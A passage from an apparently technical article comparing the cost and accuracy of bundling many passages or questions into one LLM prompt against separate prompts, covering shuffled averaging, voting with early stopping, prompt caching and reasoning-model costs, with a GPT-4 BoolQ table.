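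Shuffling helped Claude most, which gained 10 points from averaging without it and 17 with it. Changing which passages were bundled together, as well as their order, added at most 1.7 points. Results for bundles of 90 also improved greatly but remained worse than those for the smaller bundles. Averaging over shuffled orders combines each passage's scores from good and bad positions, so the scores from bad positions still add noise.

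Korikov and colleagues suggest that bundles gain more from averaging because the larger context produces more varied scores. Some of the gain may simply come from breaking ties. A single score can take only four values, so many passages are tied, while an average of 15 scores can separate them. If a model gives a passage the same score nearly every time in a separate prompt, averaging breaks few ties. In bundles, the score varies with the other passages, so the average may work like a score on a finer scale. The method is useful for ranking either way, but the gain might not carry over to yes/no questions, which have no scale to refine.

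It also uses many tokens, because the model reads every passage 15 times. If the instruction and query take 250 tokens and each passage takes 350, scoring all 90 passages once in separate prompts takes 54,000 input tokens. The reshuffled bundles take about 484,000, or nine times as many, though with half the calls. Scoring every passage 15 times in separate prompts would take 810,000, so the bundles save tokens only when repeated scores are needed.

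### Splitting the bundle instead

If large bundles lose accuracy, the obvious alternative is to use smaller ones and ask each question only once. Most of the numbers needed for a comparison come from Lin and colleagues' BoolQ experiment, in which the shared instruction and examples take 1,060 tokens and a question with its passage takes about 143. The token counts below for smaller bundles, full voting and caching follow from these lengths.

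| GPT-4 on 320 BoolQ questions | Calls | Input tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 320 | 385,000 | 90.6 |
| Bundles of 32, one round | 10 | 56,000 | 87.8 |
| Bundles of 32, five rounds, all questions | 50 | 282,000 | 90.6 |
| Bundles of 32, five rounds, early stopping | up to 50 | 122,000–150,000 | 90.9 |
| Bundles of 16, one round | 20 | 67,000 | 89.1 |
| Bundles of 8, one round | 40 | 88,000 | not tested |
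| Separate prompts, shared text cached at a tenth of the price | 320 | equivalent to 80,000 | 90.6 |

Bundles of 16 recover about half of the lost accuracy, using less than half the calls and roughly half the tokens of voting with early stopping. They get six fewer answers right than voting does, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 320 questions. Bundles of eight would also use less compute than voting. Lin and colleagues recommend a single round for bundles of fewer than 64 when efficiency matters more than accuracy.

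Caching, which was not widely available at the time of these tests, makes separate prompts the better choice here. Separate prompts would cost about 80,000 token equivalents, while voting would cost about 103,000 even with caching, because the model must read each passage at least twice. Two readings of a question cost more than a separate prompt with cached instructions if the question is longer than roughly a tenth of the shared text. The 1,060 shared tokens in this example are just above the usual minimum of 1,024 for caching.

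In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) label the emotions in short texts by asking a separate yes/no question for each of 24 labels instead of requesting them all in one reply. They reuse the stored computation for the shared beginning of the prompts, and report large gains in efficiency with no loss of accuracy.

Splitting is also faster than early stopping, because a user can send all the smaller prompts at once. With early stopping, the user has to wait for each round to finish before knowing which questions to send next. If the number of calls is strictly limited, however, large bundles are the better choice, perhaps with a second or third round.

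For reasoning models, the main cost of voting is repeated reasoning. In the earlier cost example with 3,000 reasoning tokens per question, bundling saved less than 1%, so two rounds cost nearly twice as much as separate prompts. If bundling cuts the reasoning to 750 tokens per question, three rounds are cheaper than separate prompts, but four are not.

On QQP, GPT-4 scored 87.2% both with separate prompts and with bundles of 16 asked once, so there was no lost accuracy for voting to recover. Asking each bundle once would cost 13% as much as separate prompting, while five rounds of voting with early stopping would cost at most 31%. Voting seems most attractive for tasks like QQP, where the shared text is too short to cache (about 500 tokens) but much longer than each pair of questions (about 40 tokens).
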